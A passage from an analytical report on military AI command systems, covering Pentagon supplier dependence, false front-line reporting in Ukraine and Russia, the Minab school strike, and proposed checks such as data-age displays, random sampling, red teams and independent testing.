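Michael's main remedy is to have several models, and he has promised that the Pentagon will never again depend on just one. One reason he gave, unrelated to Anthropic's terms, is that any single supplier might fall behind its rivals. The drawback is that staff have to repeat the work of connecting and testing each model on classified networks. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Defense One that it can take 18 months from announcing a need for a product to getting permission to run it on military networks.

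Having several suppliers also helps less if they share a weakness. Two American satellite companies would both have to follow an order from the US government, so Ukraine would gain more from one American and one European supplier. One company can also supply more than one part of the system. CSIS lists SpaceX, which runs Starlink, among the AI companies that have agreed to supply models for classified networks. A force that replaced Claude with Grok could then depend on the same owner for both its satellite connection and its AI model.

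Switching language models is faster when the software works with many of them. Palantir says that its platform does, and the move away from Claude within months is good evidence for this. But MSS has no such substitute for the platform itself. Moving the data model, the procedures that headquarters have written into the platform and the habits of more than 100,000 users would be much harder than replacing a language model. Stanley said that the Pentagon would rather pay for a licence than own software, so that it doesn't have to worry about development. This saves money and requires fewer programmers, but the supplier decides what changes and when.

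Owning satellites protects a country from the kind of suspension Ukraine suffered, but it is very expensive. Germany announced in 2025 that it would spend €35 billion on military space projects by 2030, though that sum covers much more than imaging satellites. A country needs many satellites to photograph the same place often, ground stations to receive the pictures, and analysts or models to examine them. Radar satellites can see through cloud, but an enemy can still jam them or hide from them.

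Hosting data at home keeps a foreign company or government from shutting down the servers, but in a country under attack it exposes them to missiles. Delta avoids this danger by using servers abroad. A copy in each place would guard against both risks, although staff would have to keep the copies synchronized and secure twice as many machines.

Contracts can protect a force more cheaply by requiring notice before a supplier withdraws, letting the customer keep the last working version, and placing a copy of the source code with a third party. Claude stayed in use for months, which gave the Pentagon time to switch. An "any lawful use" clause also prevents disputes over individual operations, but it stops a supplier from ruling out uses for which it thinks its model is too unreliable, so the military has to find the model's limits in its own tests.

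The American government decided to stop sharing intelligence with Ukraine in March 2025, and no contract would have prevented that. A force can also lose its connections and intelligence in minutes or days, while the Pentagon had months to replace a language model. A force with a limited budget should therefore probably buy a second source of images and a second communications link before a second language model.

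## When does the picture replace the commander's view of the war?

A second supplier of satellite images protects a force if the first one stops delivering, but it is little help when the force's own officers send false reports. Ukraine lost the town of Siversk in December 2025 after two brigades had reported troops in empty positions, though nobody had cut a feed or tampered with any software.

The picture would replace the commander's own view only under three conditions. First, no other source reaches the commander unless someone asks for it. Second, the system has no way to take in evidence that contradicts the picture. Third, headquarters measures success by entries in the same system, so a false entry counts as an achievement. If all three hold, the commander will probably learn of a mistake only when the enemy's actions reveal it.

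### Trenches held only on paper

The corps above the two brigades had a second source in the inspectors it regularly sent. Three anonymous defence sources cited in *Commanders of 54th and 10th brigades removed after loss of Siversk* (Kyrylenko and Petrenko, 2025) say the inspectors found nothing wrong because the brigades consistently hid the discrepancies. On 11 December 2025 the 54th Brigade was still dismissing news of the town's loss as fake, according to ArmyInform's *Siversk under Ukraine’s control* (2025).

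Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, later confirmed that commanders had given false information about the area "for a long time", according to *Measures have been taken against commanders who allowed loss of Siversk*. His confirmation makes the false reporting well established, but the story of the deceived inspectors still depends on anonymous sources.

The same sources say a general, furious at the loss, demanded a Ukrainian flag over the town by almost any means. Soldiers used scarce ground robots to bring a flag to a drone crew, who flew it to the roof of the railway station. Anyone who saw only the video might have concluded that Ukrainian troops were still there.

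Taras Chmut, who heads the military charity Come Back Alive, blames the way the army treats bad news. "Because if you report the truth, you get removed from your position," he says in Euromaidan Press' *The Soviet disease plaguing both armies*. If he is right, a brigade can report a trench as held, and it counts as a success until Russian troops occupy it. Chmut knows the army well, but he is describing its culture, and nobody has published a count of false reports.

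Dmytro Filatov, the commander of an assault regiment, describes a similar discovery near the town of Huliaipole in Kirtoka's *Command post in Huliaipole*. At briefings, the unit in charge of the sector reported that everything was under control, and he wondered why the army had sent his regiment there. His men found that the positions had long been empty, and the last soldiers they met were three or four kilometres short of those positions. On paper, one mortar had been in the same place for years. Filatov is a named witness whose men checked the ground, although an officer sent to rescue a sector has some reason to stress how badly others had run it.

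In August 2025 Russian infiltrators got more than 15 km through Ukrainian lines near Dobropillia. DeepState, the public map of the front, showed the breach on 11 August, a couple of days after the infiltration began in earnest. Ukraine's high command had better ways to find out, but a battalion commander who fought there told the Kyiv Independent (*Where is Ukraine’s front line?*, 2025) that it would have reacted later without that update.

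DeepState checks videos with hundreds of contacts in the armed forces, so it depends on the army but not on the chain of command. A sergeant can tell DeepState's staff what a brigade has not reported to its corps. Delta has no similar way to get information that a commander doesn't report. Soldiers said that units sometimes avoided blame by not reporting lost ground, which left Delta's map incomplete, according to a news article that the blog adamfoxie (2025) reposted.

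Ukrinform's *CinC Syrskyi on communication at front* summarises an interview in which Syrskyi acknowledged the problem and said he compared many sources, including DeepState. He was most concerned about neighbouring units, since a battalion that expects friendly troops on its flank may find Russians there instead.

DeepState also makes mistakes. Ukrainian commanders told the Kyiv Independent that its updates usually came two or three days after events, and the analyst Julian Röpcke, cited by 112.ua, thought it was more than a month behind in one border area.

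The Ukrainian General Staff has published maps that lagged much further behind events. On 22 November 2025, when Russian troops had nearly taken the city of Pokrovsk, it released a map that still showed them far outside. But that map was made for the public, so it is weak evidence of what generals believed. During the Dobropillia breach, for instance, spokesmen talked of a few scouts while the army was rushing some of its best units to the area.

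### Towns taken before the troops arrived

In October 2025 Vladimir Putin made a Russian general, Sergei Kuzovlev, a Hero of Russia based on a report that he had captured the city of Kupiansk. Two months later Volodymyr Zelensky recorded a video in its streets.

In April 2026 Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, claimed that his forces had taken more than 1,700 square kilometres and 80 settlements since the start of the year. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation, counted 381.5 square kilometres and 13 settlements, according to Euromaidan Press' *Moscow’s offensive has lost ground since it started* (2026). Gerasimov also announced the complete capture of the Luhansk region, which the Russian command had announced three times before.

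A leaked map suggests that such claims appear in the army's own documents as well as in public statements. The map is dated 9 April 2026, seems to come from the Russian defence ministry and shows about a dozen settlements near the town of Orikhiv as captured. Euromaidan Press' *ISW* reports that ISW found no sign that Russian troops had even entered several of them. ISW has reason to think the map is genuine but has not confirmed it.

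Russians have a slang term, "colouring in", for marking ground as taken before anyone has confirmed it, according to Nasha Niva. The Russian military blogger Roman Alekhine says soldiers told him of two maps, a real one and one for the General Staff. In his account, which Kyiv Post quotes, commanders drive their men forward to bring the real map closer to the General Staff's. War Mapper points out that a general who has reported a city captured will also find it hard to ask for the troops needed to capture it.

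Alekhine's account is second-hand and War Mapper's is an inference, but both describe harm that follows naturally from the false entry. The officer who made the entry cannot correct it without admitting the lie, so other people have to act as though it were true.

It is much harder to establish what Putin believes. ISW infers that his generals regularly show him exaggerated maps, which lead him to make unrealistic demands. Re: Russia's *Disconnected From Reality* treats many of his public claims as deliberate manipulation. On 27 November 2025 he said that Kupiansk was completely under Russian control. Seven months later he said Russian troops were 2.5 to 4 km from its western edge. Re: Russia thinks he is unlikely to have forgotten the first statement.

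Some contrary evidence does reach Putin. On 12 June 2026, nine assault soldiers spoke at a ceremonial meeting with him, and seven brought up equipment they lacked. He and his defence minister replied that the solutions existed and only had to be produced in larger numbers. Putin dismissed the complaint, and better maps would not have changed his response.

Leaders can also spot the other side's false maps more easily than their own. In September 2025 Zelensky said that captured Russian maps showed Russian troops in places Ukraine had retaken, and that the counteroffensive had liberated 160 square kilometres (Katsimon, 2025). OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw, found that events at the front did not confirm the Ukrainian reports. It could identify gains of about 50 square kilometres, mostly from DeepState's map.

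### What did Zelensky say about Delta?

The claim that Russia manipulates the information in Delta comes from Zelensky's speech to journalists on 27 September 2025. Euromaidan Press took this version of his remarks from the news agency Ukrinform, but Interfax-Ukraine's *Delta system only tracks enemy in specific settlements* (2025) quotes him making a much narrower claim.

He said Delta records where the enemy has entered, but not that only three to five men went into a village or that Ukrainian troops will soon kill them. By evening the men may be dead, he said, but someone in the United States has already shown President Trump that the village is occupied. He added that European leaders and Ukrainians misread the front in the same way.

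The symbol in Delta could be correct, since Russian soldiers were in the village. The mistake comes when someone shades the area as Russian-controlled because soldiers were seen there. Russia can exploit this by sending a few men into a village with a flag, without tampering with the software. In these remarks Zelensky did not accuse Russia of hacking Delta or entering false data.

ISW had described this mechanism a month earlier in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 27, 2025* (2025). It said that its own layer of Russian advances did not separate lasting positions from brief infiltrations, and that Russian actors used maps of such movements to exaggerate their presence. That supports Zelensky's general point, but nobody has publicly confirmed that Trump saw a map based on Delta, or that one changed American policy.

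In remarks reported in 112.ua's *Zelensky on Russian disinformation*, Zelensky also suggested a simpler route, saying that Russian officers brief the Americans too. He said he could not understand how views of the battlefield differed so much when his partners had their own satellites. Because of those satellites, Delta was never Washington's only source.

He had an obvious interest in disputing maps that showed Ukraine losing. The soldiers who complained about Delta described the opposite error, in which hidden losses make Ukraine's position look better than it is. Both errors can occur on the same map. A village could still have a red symbol for three Russians who died that morning and a blue one for a Ukrainian platoon that left a month ago.

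### A situation report made of data fields

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (2026) requires all Marine Corps units to file operational situation reports through ODIN, an app inside MSS, from 7 July 2026. It also requires commanders to activate their MSS licences and name key staff who will do the same.

Units used to write these reports as text, and each headquarters merged those from lower units into its own. ODIN takes structured data instead. It fills in some fields from official databases, and AI combines figures on personnel, equipment and supplies into one dashboard. The U.S. Marine Corps (2026) wants the app to become its "single source of truth" for operational data.

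Neither announcement explains what happens to a report that does not fit the form. ODIN may have a field for comments, and the Marine Corps planned to issue detailed instructions in a separate order. The existing rules on what situation reports must contain also stay in force until the Marine Corps has rewritten them.

Suppose a company has 95% of its people and all its vehicles, but half its sergeants arrived last week and its commander thinks it would fall apart in an attack. The dashboard could still show it as ready to fight. The Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem* gives similar examples of what a common operational picture leaves out, such as whether soldiers trust new replacements and whether a unit has enough protection against drones to move.

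The Marines have kept two other written channels, but both are slow. Active units send after-action reports within 30 days of finishing an operation or major exercise, and reserve units within 60. Units in combat send a monthly history by the 15th of the following month, so an event on 1 July might not appear until 45 days later. These reports will help historians and trainers more than a general who has to make a decision the next day, so a company commander who wants to inform that decision would need to phone.

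Under the old system, writing and merging reports took time, and neighbouring units could not easily see each other's information. Every headquarters that rewrote a report could also soften it. If ODIN takes spare parts data directly from the supply database, a battalion will find it harder to hide a shortage, but any errors in the database will also go directly into ODIN.

The order does not make the dashboard a general's only source, and there is no sign that the Marines judge success by what it shows. Whether contrary evidence can reach commanders depends on the form and on how they treat people who phone.

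### Commanding from a video screen

Live video lets a commander see events without relying on subordinates' reports. Filatov watched a livestream as a battalion's staff fled their command post in Huliaipole. Members of that headquarters said 17 of them had faced three Russians, while observers from Filatov's regiment clearly saw only one. Kirtoka recalls a 2020 case in which soldiers described a heroic defence, but recorded footage showed they had run without firing.

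A commander's screens cover less of the front than they seem to. UnHerd describes Bereza, a Ukrainian brigade commander, giving orders by voice message in a bunker in front of three monitors. Two of the monitors were each split into four, so he had nine pictures for 20 km of front, or one for every 2.2 km, and two went black while the reporter was there.

A working feed does not always show the enemy. Jacoby visited a command post where five men were watching about three dozen feeds. None showed a soldier, weapon or vehicle, because both armies had learned to hide from drones.

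Video can also excite the people who watch it. Ukrainska Pravda's *Fighting in the Matrix* (2025) describes its reporters' "pure, unfiltered hunter's excitement" when a tank appeared on a screen at the command post of Ukraine's Nemesis drone regiment. They noted that the same tank would have filled them with dread in the field. A senior officer who feels that excitement may follow that one tank and neglect the rest of the front.

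The Modern War Institute warns of an "illusion of control", in which seeing more tempts a brigade commander to intervene in small actions. Intervening can be right, for example when a drone shows an ambush that a squad on the ground cannot see. But the squad leader knows who is wounded and how much ammunition is left, and a brigade commander who spends ten minutes directing eight soldiers is not commanding the several thousand others in the brigade during that time.

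CEPA recommends that senior officers explain what they want to achieve and let junior officers work out how, partly because every transmission helps the enemy find a command post.

The problem can occur at much lower levels of command. Modern War Institute's *Data Defeat* notes that an artillery headquarters has a team whose only job is to make sense of incoming data. A rifle company commander has no such team, but may now receive drone feeds, satellite images, reports of electronic signals and messages from several chat rooms.

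Visitors' accounts are good evidence that senior officers command from screens, but they do not show whether those officers' decisions are better or worse than a lieutenant's would have been. Eastern Brief's *One Army, Two Generals* reports an anonymous officer's complaint that Syrskyi wanted to decide even the exact location of a trench. The complaint comes from a single hostile source, and a general can micromanage the placement of trenches without live video.

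### Which conditions hold?

| Case | Was there another regular source? | Could contrary evidence get in? | Was success measured in the same system? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The corps above Siversk | Inspections, which the brigades deceived | Apparently not before the town was being lost | Probably, if Chmut is right | Syrskyi's confirmation, with anonymous sources for the details |
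| Ukraine's high command at Dobropillia | Yes, including DeepState | Yes, after a few days | Partly | Named and anonymous testimony |
| Putin and Kupiansk | Unknown | Some could | Yes | Public statements, with inference about his beliefs |
| CENTCOM and the Minab school | Yes | Warnings did, but the 2019 note did not | Partly | Anonymous accounts of official inquiries |
| Ukrainian drone units | Yes | Yes, because rival units can object | Yes, through points for confirmed hits | Official descriptions and named testimony |
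| Marine units using ODIN | Yes | Unknown | No sign of it | The order itself |
| American views of Ukraine | Yes | Yes | No | Zelensky's statement |

None of these cases clearly meets all three conditions. Siversk comes closest, but no account of it mentions AI. The Minab strike has more to do with software, because some CENTCOM staff expected MSS to flag old records. However, they could have consulted other sources.

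The most widespread of the three problems is measuring success by the system's own counts. Delta verified 130,000 targets in two months of 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russo-Ukrainian war, day 1323*, and CENTCOM published running totals of the targets it struck in Iran. Even if these counts are accurate, they are weak evidence of who is winning. Defense One cites Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, who sees "operational excellence" in the Iran campaign but no "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the war's aims.

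### Is the organisation more important than the software?

The sociologist Anthony King argues in *AI, Automation, and War* (2025) that much of the literature has "fetishized AI as a technology" and ignored its organisational side. Defense One quotes his view that people should understand military AI above all through the structure of the organisations that use it.

In the front-line cases, what happens to an officer who reports a lost trench matters more than which app the report goes into. Ukraine removed the commanders responsible for Siversk only after the town had fallen. In April 2026 it dismissed a brigade commander and a corps commander over lost positions, poor supplies and concealment of the true situation, according to the Kyiv Independent's *14th Brigade, 10th Corps commanders dismissed*. Relatives had just published photographs of starving soldiers, but Ukrainska Pravda's sources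 said the army had decided on the dismissals several days earlier. Dismissals may encourage commanders to report honestly or teach them to hide their losses more carefully.

King's argument can go too far if it treats the technology as incidental, because software changes how much work it takes to lie and how far the lie spreads. Russian soldiers used to walk into a village to film themselves with a flag. From June to August 2026, ISW found at least 35 videos that appeared to use AI to add or alter soldiers and flags. Detection software rated at least ten as altered with high confidence. In one, the soldier was implausibly tall. According to ISW's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), some units may have used such videos to convince their superiors that they had met deadlines.

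The villages in the background of the faked videos were usually real, so checking the location would not expose them. A system that automatically matched video to terrain could accept one as confirmation of an advance. But superiors were not always fooled. A Russian source reported that a general had dismissed a regiment's commander and a battalion commander after one such video.

False reports about a force's own troops could spread in a similar way. If a brigade wrongly reported that it still held an abandoned trench, Delta's software might suggest that the men moving around it were friendly. A language model asked to summarise the sector would probably repeat that the brigade was holding its line. An officer would then see the same claim in the brigade's report, the software's suggestion and the summary, even though the brigade was the only source.

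The case for a shared digital picture is that it is faster and more complete than what it replaced, and that it keeps a record. If a brigade tells its corps over the radio that it holds a trench, there may be nothing to examine later. A database entry can record where its information came from, and software can compare it with other data. A simple search for positions that had not changed in a year would have found Filatov's mortar. But someone has to run the search and want to know the answer, and at Minab the false entry was on record for years.

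Supply data could provide another check. Drones now carry most of the food, water and ammunition to Ukraine's forward positions, so software could flag any trench that had received nothing for two weeks. The alert would not prove that the trench was empty. In the brigade whose commander lost his post in April 2026, soldiers were still in position, drinking rainwater, even though one soldier's wife said deliveries sometimes took seven to 14 days and communications failed for three or four days.

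## What makes gaps and errors in the picture visible?

A search for trenches that receive no supplies checks the brigade's reports against data the brigade did not write. Since US missiles hit the school in Minab, CENTCOM has added similar checks to its targeting. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), relaying a September Bloomberg report, says CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to MSS. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is used by the military or civilians. CENTCOM has also added more open-source intelligence, such as public information about civilian activity, and tightened how staff review and refresh planned targets before a strike.

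MSS still cannot correct the official databases. If it flags a "naval facility" as a probable school, someone has to get the record changed, and until that happens, any other system that uses the record will show the old label. This limit is reasonable because software that could rewrite official records could also fill them with its own mistakes. Pentagon officials also say that MSS does not remove targets by itself, so a flagged site stays on the target list until someone removes it.

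CENTCOM could test the changes by running them on the data it held on 27 February 2026, the day before the strike. The software ought to flag the school without flagging too many other targets. Staff could investigate 40 flagged targets out of 1,000, but if the software flagged 700, the school might get no more attention than before.

### Four changes to the display

The simplest improvement is to show the age of every item. A building's record might have an image from yesterday, an edit from last month and a 2013 check of the building's use. If the display shows only the newest date, the whole record looks current. Showing when someone last checked the building's use would have helped at Minab.

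Marta Bo, a legal researcher at the Asser Institute, says platforms like MSS can already flag old data and prompt further checks, but planners have to configure them to do so. *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Bo, 2026) argues that if old data did enter the system, the failure to configure it properly would itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions. Commanders can also bypass warnings about old intelligence, as CNN's sources said senior commanders did before the Iran war. Requiring a named officer to record a reason for each override would make it harder to bypass warnings for hundreds of targets at once.

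Showing where each report came from lets an officer check whether five reports come from five separate sightings, but only if someone has linked the reports and the officer opens the links. This is harder with open sources, because ten websites may have copied a building's description from the same old page.

Investigators also need to trace where information came from. After US air strikes in Iraq in February 2024, a senior American official said AI had helped to identify the targets. CENTCOM later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026). The strikes killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Bo recommends better logs of decisions, perhaps using blockchain to reveal tampering. These logs could show what the software suggested and who accepted it, but not whether the original intelligence was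 right.

A third measure is to shade the map by how recently a sensor covered each area, so that an officer can distinguish ground that looked empty from ground nobody looked at. The danger is that officers will read "covered" as "empty". Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 10% chance of a launcher in a wood and that the detector finds 60% of launchers. If a drone passes over and the detector finds nothing, the chance is still about 4%:

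(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 0.04

A second pass at the same angle may add little, because trees that hid the launcher the first time will probably hide it again. A radar or a lower-flying drone would be more useful. The shading is also sensitive. An enemy who obtained it would know where to hide, so a force may be reluctant to show it to allies.

A map that outlines protected sites in blue should also show which of the other buildings someone has checked for civilians. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack, but the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026).

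The display can show disagreement between sources instead of merging them into one answer. For Minab, it might have listed "naval facility (target database)", "changed use (analyst's note, 2019)" and "school (public map)". An officer who saw all three would have had an obvious reason to stop. This works only for sources that someone has connected to the system, and the 2019 note was not connected.

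Sources also constantly disagree about details that don't matter, such as the spelling of a street name, so someone has to decide which disagreements to show. An enemy could label a missile depot as a school on a public map that anyone can edit. A disagreement about a site should therefore prompt a closer look, which would expose a false label on either a depot or a school.

### Estimating what the map missed

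None of these measures reveals how many objects the detector has missed. Staff can estimate the number by examining a random sample of the places where the map shows nothing.

In another invented example, a display shows 20,000 map squares as empty. Analysts pick 200 at random, examine them closely and find that three contain a vehicle or weapon the map should have shown. That is 1.5% of the sample, which suggests about 300 such squares among the 20,000. With only three finds, the estimate is very uncertain. The standard exact 95% confidence interval for the proportion runs from 0.31% to 4.32%, or from about 60 squares to about 860.

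Suppose the map correctly shows objects in 700 other squares. It then covers about 70% of the occupied squares, though the true figure could plausibly be from 45% to 92%. A commander still learns more from this range than from a map with no estimate. A larger sample would narrow the range. If analysts examined 2,000 squares and found 30 that were occupied, the estimate would again be 300, with an interval from about 200 to a little over 400. At five minutes a square, the work would grow from 17 hours to 167.

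Even if all 200 sampled squares were empty, the area could still contain about 300 occupied squares, because a sample of that size would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

The sample has to be random. If analysts choose the squares they find suspicious, they will probably find more launchers, but the result will not show how many are missing from the picture elsewhere. The analysts also need better evidence than the detector had. If they look at the same blurred image, they may miss the same camouflaged launcher, and the estimate will be too low. Their own false alarms would make the estimate too high. An analyst who wrongly sees something in one empty square in 100 will report about two false finds in a sample of 200, so somebody should confirm each find.

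The same method works for old records. Before a war, staff could draw 100 targets at random from a list of 1,000 and check each one from scratch. If five were wrong, the commander would know that the list probably contained dozens of errors and could delay the strikes that depended on old intelligence. That result could justify checking the whole list, but the sample couldn't replace the full check because any particular target would have only a one in ten chance of being included.

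### People who argue with the picture

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Whether approval is enough depends largely on what the person approving a strike can compare it with.

Target vetting is optional under US doctrine. Making it compulsory would help only if reviewers used evidence from outside the record they were checking. Repeated reviews did not correct the Minab entry.

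A headquarters can also appoint a small team, often called a red team, to argue that the picture is wrong. For each target, the team would look for evidence that the site was civilian, empty or in a different location. Ten minutes of searching public sources would be enough to find a school's website, though not to settle a difficult case. At that rate, checking 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or just over a working week for four people.

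A team assigned to find errors in the picture needs access to the raw reports and the authority to delay a strike. Members who depend on the commander for promotion may learn to raise only small objections. If they object to everything, staff will stop listening. The commander can test the team by planting errors in an exercise and counting how many it catches.

Exercises can test the rest of the headquarters in the same way. Staff might work through a target list with 40 false records hidden in it, once with MSS and once without. If they caught fewer with MSS, that would suggest they trusted it too much. The organisers would have to keep the false records on a separate copy of the system, since a forgotten one could later be treated as a real target.

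The 18th Airborne Corps' 2021 trial compared analysts with and without the models, which is close to the on-and-off part of this design. But the trial concerned objects in images, so it does not show whether staff would notice an outdated record.

Switching the system off also shows whether a unit can continue without it, as Ukrainian command posts had to during the July 2025 Starlink outage. A planned exercise would let a headquarters find out which maps, phone numbers and procedures it lacks before an enemy or a supplier interrupts the system.

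### Who tests the system?

A headquarters that tests itself has reasons to be lenient, as does a programme office that wants its software to succeed. The Pentagon's main independent tester is the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office that Congress created in 1983 after scandals over failed weapons. It reports directly to the defence secretary and Congress. In December 2024 it issued *DOD Manual 5000.101*, which sets procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in operational conditions.

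Five months later, on 27 May 2025, Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and he expected to save $300 million a year. Civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office's list of programmes to oversee shrank from 265 to 173, according to a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026). Some programmes left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight.

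GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. Some had to assess programmes outside their expertise. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, and they had less space for classified work. The reduced space would particularly hinder testing of MSS, whose most sensitive versions run on secret and top secret networks.

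Software that the Pentagon buys quickly may escape this scrutiny entirely. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track route were on the office's list. Staff told GAO they feared the services could use the route to avoid some tests. GAO asked whether explicit requirements are needed to make the office oversee such programmes, along with classified ones. The office had already lost most of its staff when Feinberg promised rigorous testing of MSS in March 2026, though it was the one best placed to check that testing.

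Outsiders can now see less of the work of DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons testing office. On 14 May 2026 its website still listed every annual report since 2000, according to the Project On Government Oversight. By 31 July all of them were gone, including the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (DOT&E, 2026), dated March. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation.

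The stated reason was to strengthen operational security. A detailed list of a system's weaknesses would help an enemy, but these reports were unclassified, and some had been public for 25 years. POGO points out that one law requires an unclassified annual report and another requires the Pentagon to post its reports to Congress online.

Secrecy about particular strikes makes outside checking even harder. The military has not officially accepted responsibility for Minab, although Admiral Cooper of CENTCOM testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), the commentator Brian Hudson objects that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, order an independent audit and report publicly after grave harm to civilians. A pause during a war could lead to deaths on the attacker's side. An audit of similar target records would not require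 a pause, because strikes on recently checked targets could continue while auditors worked through the list.

### Palantir's case for protecting civilians

Palantir argues that its software can make such harm less likely. In a March 2026 letter published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Palantir (2026) quotes its human rights policy. The policy says protecting human rights requires working with institutions whose tasks are in tension with some of those rights, and commits the company to promoting its software's role in protecting vulnerable people. By November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) was describing a focus on civilian protection that "anticipates its challenge in a divided Washington".

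A program can compare every target with school registers, hospital lists and public maps, while a tired analyst may check only a few. Palantir's Collateral Concern Check already searches for such places near a proposed target. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could help militaries improve their record. She also said humans should remain accountable.

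Shabibi's analysis found no evidence of reduced harm in Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's early detection models in December 2017. It provides little evidence about a tool that searches for schools. But without a demonstrated reduction in deaths, Palantir's case depends on what newer software could do.

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries currently use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. If he is right, better checks might not reduce the total harm. For example, if a new check cut the share of wrongly identified targets from 2% to 1%, but the force used the time it saved to strike 900 targets instead of 300, the number of wrong targets would rise from six to nine.

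Palantir's statement that it is not responsible for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence is also hard to reconcile with a promise to protect civilians, because the new checks are meant to find such deficiencies. A customer could resolve the ambiguity in the contract by specifying which errors the software must flag and letting an independent tester plant examples of each.
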